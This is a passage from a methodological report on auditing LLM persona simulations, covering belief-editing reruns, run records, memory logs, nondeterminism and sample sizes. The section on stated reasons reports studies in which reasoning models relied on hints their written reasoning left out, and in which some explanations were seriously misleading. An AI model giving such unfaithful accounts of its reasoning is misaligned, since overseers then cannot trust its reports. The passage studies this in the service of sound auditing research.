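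| What the auditor changes | Only the entry holds the belief | A reflection repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| The entry | 5 | 15 |
| The reflection | – | 14 |
| Both | – | 5 |

The entry clearly matters in the left column, but in the right column editing it alone does almost nothing, because either text is enough to keep Marcus away from Dana. The effect appears only when both change, so an auditor who edited only the entry would wrongly conclude that the belief has no influence on him. As with deleted memories, the same idea may also remain in a plan, a summary of the week or a recent conversation.

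If the auditor also changes the memories that support a belief, the test no longer isolates the belief's effect. Deleting Tuesday's encounter removes both Marcus's belief and his experience of Dana walking past him, and either loss could change his behaviour. When the belief was only inferred from answers and has no entry, editing memories may be the only option, and the auditor has to interpret the result more cautiously. When the belief was read from the model's activations, the auditor can edit it by adding or subtracting the vector while the model writes.

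A few controls guard against false results. The auditor should first restore the snapshot unedited and check that Marcus behaves as he did in the original scene, because a checkpoint with missing variables would change him before the test began. A similar edit to an irrelevant belief, such as whether Priya likes gardening, shows how much any edit disturbs the model. In the tests of MemDoctor, just reordering the sentences of a memory sometimes changed an answer. The new value must also be consistent with the rest of the prompt. If Marcus's belief drops to 0.1 while his memories still describe two snubs, the model may respond to the contradiction.

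The auditor also needs actions that are easy to compare. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a study that uses Concordia, characters choose actions from a list, so their choices are easy to count. But a list can suggest actions a character wouldn't have considered. If it includes "ask Priya", Marcus may choose that when he would otherwise have left the parcel to chance. Free-text replies avoid this problem, but someone has to sort them into categories, preferably without knowing which version produced each one.

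A positive result shows that the text influenced the model in the scene tested. The same belief may make no difference in another scene, such as when Marcus decides on Friday whether to lend Dana a ladder.

### When the stated reason is wrong

Asking Marcus why he didn't go to Dana would be much less work. Many systems do something similar when a model fills in a field such as "reason for change". Suppose he says he asked Priya because she is usually at home on Thursdays. The edit-and-rerun test might show that removing this fact doesn't change his choice, while removing his belief about Dana changes it in most runs. His explanation would then be wrong about why he chose Priya, even if she is usually at home on Thursdays.

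Experiments on language models have found many such omissions. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. This comparison is a form of edit and rerun, so it can reveal an influence that the model leaves out of its reasoning.

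A model could easily use those hints without mentioning them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested hints that were harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to do substantial work to get from the hint to the answer, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a complicated plan than to a simple nudge. Marcus's reluctance to approach Dana is closer to a nudge, since the model needs no long calculation to get from "she is annoyed with me" to "ask someone else".

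A log may be useful even if it doesn't describe causes correctly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations of their answers help an observer predict what the models will do in related cases. The explanations did help, and more than other models' explanations of the same answers did, but a minority were seriously misleading.

A researcher can measure this kind of usefulness for a persona's log. One predictor sees only the events up to Wednesday, another also sees Marcus's belief entries and stated reasons, and both forecast what he will do on Thursday:

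gain = accuracy with the log − accuracy without it

If the log raises accuracy from 55% to 70% over many such decisions, it contains information that was not obvious from the events alone. That would be enough for a researcher who wants to identify runs where a quarrel is likely. But the entry about Dana could predict Marcus's choices without influencing them, because the snubs that produced the entry are also in his memories. A designer who lowered the belief to prevent the quarrel might then find that nothing changed. Showing that the belief made Marcus avoid Dana therefore requires the edited rerun, however well the log predicts his choices.

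## What makes records from different runs comparable?

To test whether a belief changes what a persona does, an auditor compares runs that differ only in that belief. Other differences can go unnoticed because a simulation depends on many small choices that are easy to leave out of a description. Downes (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published simulation of the naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared name for something. The original paper mentions that the model is told to answer as an outside observer rather than a player, a detail readers could easily overlook. Without that instruction, the share of runs that settled on the name the agents individually favoured rose from 0.35 to 1.00, and the agents settled three times as fast. Downes used a different model, so the effect in the original study may have been larger or smaller.

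### What a run record holds

A run record should contain everything that could make two runs differ.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, temperature, other sampling settings, random seed and hardware | Each can change the output |
| Software version, full prompts, and the rules for reading replies and retrying failed calls | A retry can hide a refusal, and a bad parsing rule can look like a change of mind |
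| Starting descriptions, memories, goals and beliefs | Two runs of "Marcus" may begin with different pasts |
| Every write, change and deletion | An auditor can rebuild the store |
| Items retrieved at each call, with their scores | They show what the persona had to work with |
| Raw output, and the action the software took from it | They separate the model's mistakes from the software's |
| Every probe, its answers and the snapshot it used | They show when someone questioned the persona, and in what state |
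| Simulated and real time | Decay follows simulated time, while a hosted model can change in real time |
| How the run ended | Leaving out failed runs can bias an average |

Some published projects already keep much of this. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific discovery, saves seeds, model versions, the provider's identifier for each call, and a hash of each prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text does. It can confirm that two prompts match but can't restore a lost one, so a record needs the prompts as well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, also records which program files had unsaved changes when a run began.

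That study leaves incomplete runs out of its release. Doing the same with a simulated town could make it look friendlier than it was, if quarrels between neighbours tend to go on until the run hits a spending limit. *LLM-IDEA* reports that four of its runs hit such a limit.

### Rebuilding the store at any moment

An append-only log is a list to which software adds entries but never changes or removes them. Here is part of one for Marcus:

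| Simulated time | Entry | Text of record 412 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 18:01 | Add the record | "Dana has an interview at the hospital on Friday" |
| 7 March, 23:00 | Replace its text | "Dana is looking for work" |
| 20 March, 23:00 | Delete the record | – |

A program can reconstruct what Marcus's store held on any date by taking his starting memories and applying every entry up to that date. For 5 March, the result includes the interview. For 10 March it includes the vaguer text, and for 21 March it includes no record of the interview. Each entry has to contain the resulting text, because if it contained only an instruction such as "summarize record 412", the model might write a different summary the second time.

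The log also has to include searches. In designs like Smallville's, a log of only writes and deletions would restore the wording of the memories but not their ranking.

If the program saves a snapshot every simulated night, it can rebuild the memory state by applying only the entries made since the last one. In Memora, their benchmark for outdated facts, Uddin and colleagues record the full memory state before and after every session and use these records to mark answers. Ding and colleagues also combine a stream of events with snapshots in the test they propose, which measures how well systems change and recover what they store. In a pilot, they found that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information the test needs.

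An append-only log still holds the interview after Marcus's store has lost it. If the words came from a real participant who has withdrawn, the researcher has to delete them from the log too, even though its design doesn't allow deletions.

One solution is to keep personal text in a separate table and put only record numbers in the log. Erasing the text then leaves an entry showing that a record existed. Another solution is to encrypt each participant's text with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Either method has to cover saved prompts, outputs and snapshots too. Even a hash can reveal what a short sentence said, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the two.

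Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back an erased record, so the software has to reapply any erasures made since the snapshot before anyone uses the restored copy. After an erasure, an auditor can still see that Marcus had a record and when he retrieved it, but can no longer check whether a summary of it was accurate.

### Replaying a run and running it again

A replay feeds the model's saved outputs back into the software without calling the model again. If the software produces the same prompts and the same store as the original run, the record is complete. If, for example, the prompt for call 212 doesn't match the original, the record is missing something that happened earlier.

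A replay can't show what Marcus would have done in other circumstances. If the auditor changes Marcus's rate of memory decay on Tuesday, Wednesday's prompt may contain different memories, but the saved output would still be a reply to the old prompt. To test the change, the auditor can replay the run up to Tuesday and call the model from there. Replaying part of a run can also recover a snapshot that nobody saved.

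Reruns call the model afresh from the same starting state, so they show how typical the recorded behaviour was. A replay can't show this because it repeats the original outcome every time. If Marcus avoided Dana in the original run but did so in only three of 20 reruns, a researcher shouldn't build a theory on his avoiding her.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same prompt can produce different text even at a temperature of 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd,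 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore shift the model's probabilities slightly, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. The lab points out that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data, and disputes the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

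The lab fixed this by rewriting the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical, but the rewritten operations are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models. The hardware has to stay the same too, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of graphics processors also change a model's responses.

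Small differences matter more for a persona than for a single answer, because the software stores what the persona says and builds later prompts from it. If each call has an independent 1% chance of producing different text, a run with 500 calls has about a 99% chance of differing from the original at least once.

Most simulations use a temperature above 0, so the model draws each token at random according to its probability. A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Suppose Marcus says "yes" whenever the draw is below the probability of that word, and the draw is 0.600. If rounding moves the probability from 0.601 to 0.599, his answer changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Personas are therefore most likely to give different answers across runs when they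 are undecided.

Repeating a run exactly helps an auditor trace a fault, but it doesn't measure how widely a persona's behaviour varies. Twenty identical answers contain no more information than one, so an experiment also needs runs with different random draws.

### When the model is gone

Researchers can't apply the lab's remedy to a model that another company hosts, and the company may change the model at any time, so results can drift. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind a reply. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a new fingerprint means the system has changed, but users can't go back to an earlier configuration. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with simulated survey respondents in which the same ChatGPT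 prompt gave different distributions of answers over time.

Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it. A replay still works because it needs only the saved outputs, but starting a new branch from an old snapshot requires running the model. A researcher who expects to need new branches should use a model with downloadable weights and keep a copy. Otherwise, a later team can only repeat the study on another model, which tests whether the finding generalizes.

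### Two branches from one snapshot

Branching means saving a snapshot of a persona's state and running copies that differ in one respect. It extends the edited rerun for beliefs to any part of that state, including a single memory. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much Tuesday's encounter, when Dana walked past without answering, contributes to Marcus's belief that she is annoyed with him. The auditor takes a snapshot from Thursday morning and makes two sets of copies, or arms. The auditor deletes the memory from one arm, along with any reflection or summary that repeats it, and leaves it in the other. Each copy then rates Dana's annoyance from 0 to 1.

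When an auditor removes a record, the next-ranked memory may take its place in the prompt. If that memory is about Dana shouting at a delivery driver, the comparison measures the effect of swapping one memory for another, not just of removing one. The auditor can avoid this by replacing the removed record with a neutral one of similar length, such as one about Dana's cat sleeping on the wall.

If the branches continue beyond the first question, the snapshot has to include the whole town, because other residents will react to what Marcus does. The branches will also diverge. Ma and colleagues saw this when they tested assistants that differed only in their memory systems. What an assistant remembered shaped its replies, which could send the conversations in different directions. In a branching experiment, memory causes some of this divergence and chance causes the rest, and only repeated runs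 can separate the two.

### How many runs?

Suppose the ratings average 0.62 with the memory and 0.50 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each arm. For n runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is

standard error = 0.20 × √(2 / n)

The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting a real difference of 0.12 with each experiment size, if the auditor accepts only differences of at least 1.96 standard errors.

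| Runs per arm | Standard error | Difference of 0.12, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.063 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 44 | 0.043 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 80 | 0.032 | 3.8 | 97% |

With 20 runs per arm, the result is ambiguous. If the memory had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 6% of experiments. With 80 runs per arm, chance would produce the same difference or a larger one in only about one in 7,000. Quadrupling the runs only halves the standard error, so detecting an effect of 0.06 as reliably as one of 0.12 would take about 175 runs per arm instead of 44.

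*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends letting the observed uncertainty determine the number of runs. An auditor can estimate the standard deviation from a few trial runs and then fix the number. Adding runs until the difference passes the threshold would make false positives more likely.

Under the same guideline, a replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original mean. That margin can work for an accuracy score averaged over a large dataset, which may vary little between runs. It is far too wide for Marcus's ratings, where it would extend from the mean of 0.62 down to 0.22. A team that forgot to include the memory and got 0.50 would appear to have replicated the result. A margin based on standard errors is stricter, since two averages from 80 runs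 each should differ by no more than about 0.06 in 95% of cases.

### What the shared snapshot saves

The auditor could instead run the town from the beginning 160 times, with Tuesday's encounter in half of the runs. Marcus would then reach Thursday with a different history each time. In some runs Dana would have lent him a ladder, and in others they would have argued about the hedge. When both arms start from one snapshot, that history is the same on both sides:

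rating with the memory = history + effect of the memory + chance

rating without it = history + chance

Subtracting one from the other removes the effect of their shared history. Suppose differences in history added variation with a standard deviation of 0.20, as large as the variation from chance. Complete runs would then have a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.20²), or 0.28. With 80 runs per arm, the difference of 0.12 would be 2.7 standard errors instead of 3.8. Matching the branched experiment's precision would take 160 complete runs per arm, and each would need more computation because it also has to simulate the days before Thursday.

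However, the result applies to only one history. In a run where Dana lent Marcus the ladder, he might have dismissed Tuesday's encounter. To find out, the auditor has to branch from snapshots of several runs.

### Many runs of one persona are not many people

Rerunning Marcus 160 times gives a precise estimate of how the memory affects Marcus. It says little about how being ignored affects people in general, because another persona may react differently. Suppose the effect varies between personas with a standard deviation of 0.15. For k personas with m runs per arm each, the standard error of the average effect is

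standard error = √(0.15² / k + 2 × 0.20² / (k × m))

Both designs in the table use 160 runs.

| Design | Standard error of the average effect across personas | An effect of 0.12, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus alone, 80 runs per arm | 0.153 | 0.8 |
| 40 personas, 2 runs per arm each | 0.040 | 3.0 |

Running Marcus more times could never bring the standard error below 0.15 or measure how much other personas vary. A researcher who treated the 160 runs as 160 participants would greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

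Forty personas also aren't equivalent to forty people, because one model generates them all. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared the results with human data. Nine examined how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than among people. In one study, GPT-4 played a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. It reproduced the popular human answers of 33, 50 and 66 but gave other answers much less often than people do. The study tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and still found too little variation.

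### What published studies report

Downes also reviewed 28 published simulations. In 77% of cases, the descriptions left open how the software built its prompts and interpreted the replies, and no paper fully specified its main call to the model. Downes proposes adding five sections to ODD, the standard format for describing agent-based models, covering details such as how the software assembles prompts, writes memories into them and retries failed calls.

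The 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed have similar gaps. The review's table of design choices lists the temperature as unreported for 12 of them. All but one of the studies tested whether their results held under some change of prompt, model or settings, though nine did so only in part.

Existing documentation standards don't fill these gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that a model card describes what a developer trained but not how a researcher queried it, and that a widely used reproducibility checklist only partly covers an agent run.

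Some recent projects on memory release enough material for another team to examine individual answers as well as averages. Uddin and colleagues have published their code and data, and Ma and colleagues have published their simulated users, prompts, evaluation traces and code.

The number of runs is harder to compare across studies. The table by Wu and colleagues lists how many agents each study used, from one to about a million, but not how many times it ran the simulation. Alqithami's comparison of forgetting policies had ten runs per condition. With that many runs, the difference in Marcus's ratings would be only 1.3 standard errors. Adding agents doesn't make up for a lack of runs when the agents influence one another. If all million residents of a simulated town end up believing the same rumour, that is still one outcome, and more runs are needed to find out whether the rumour usually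 spreads.
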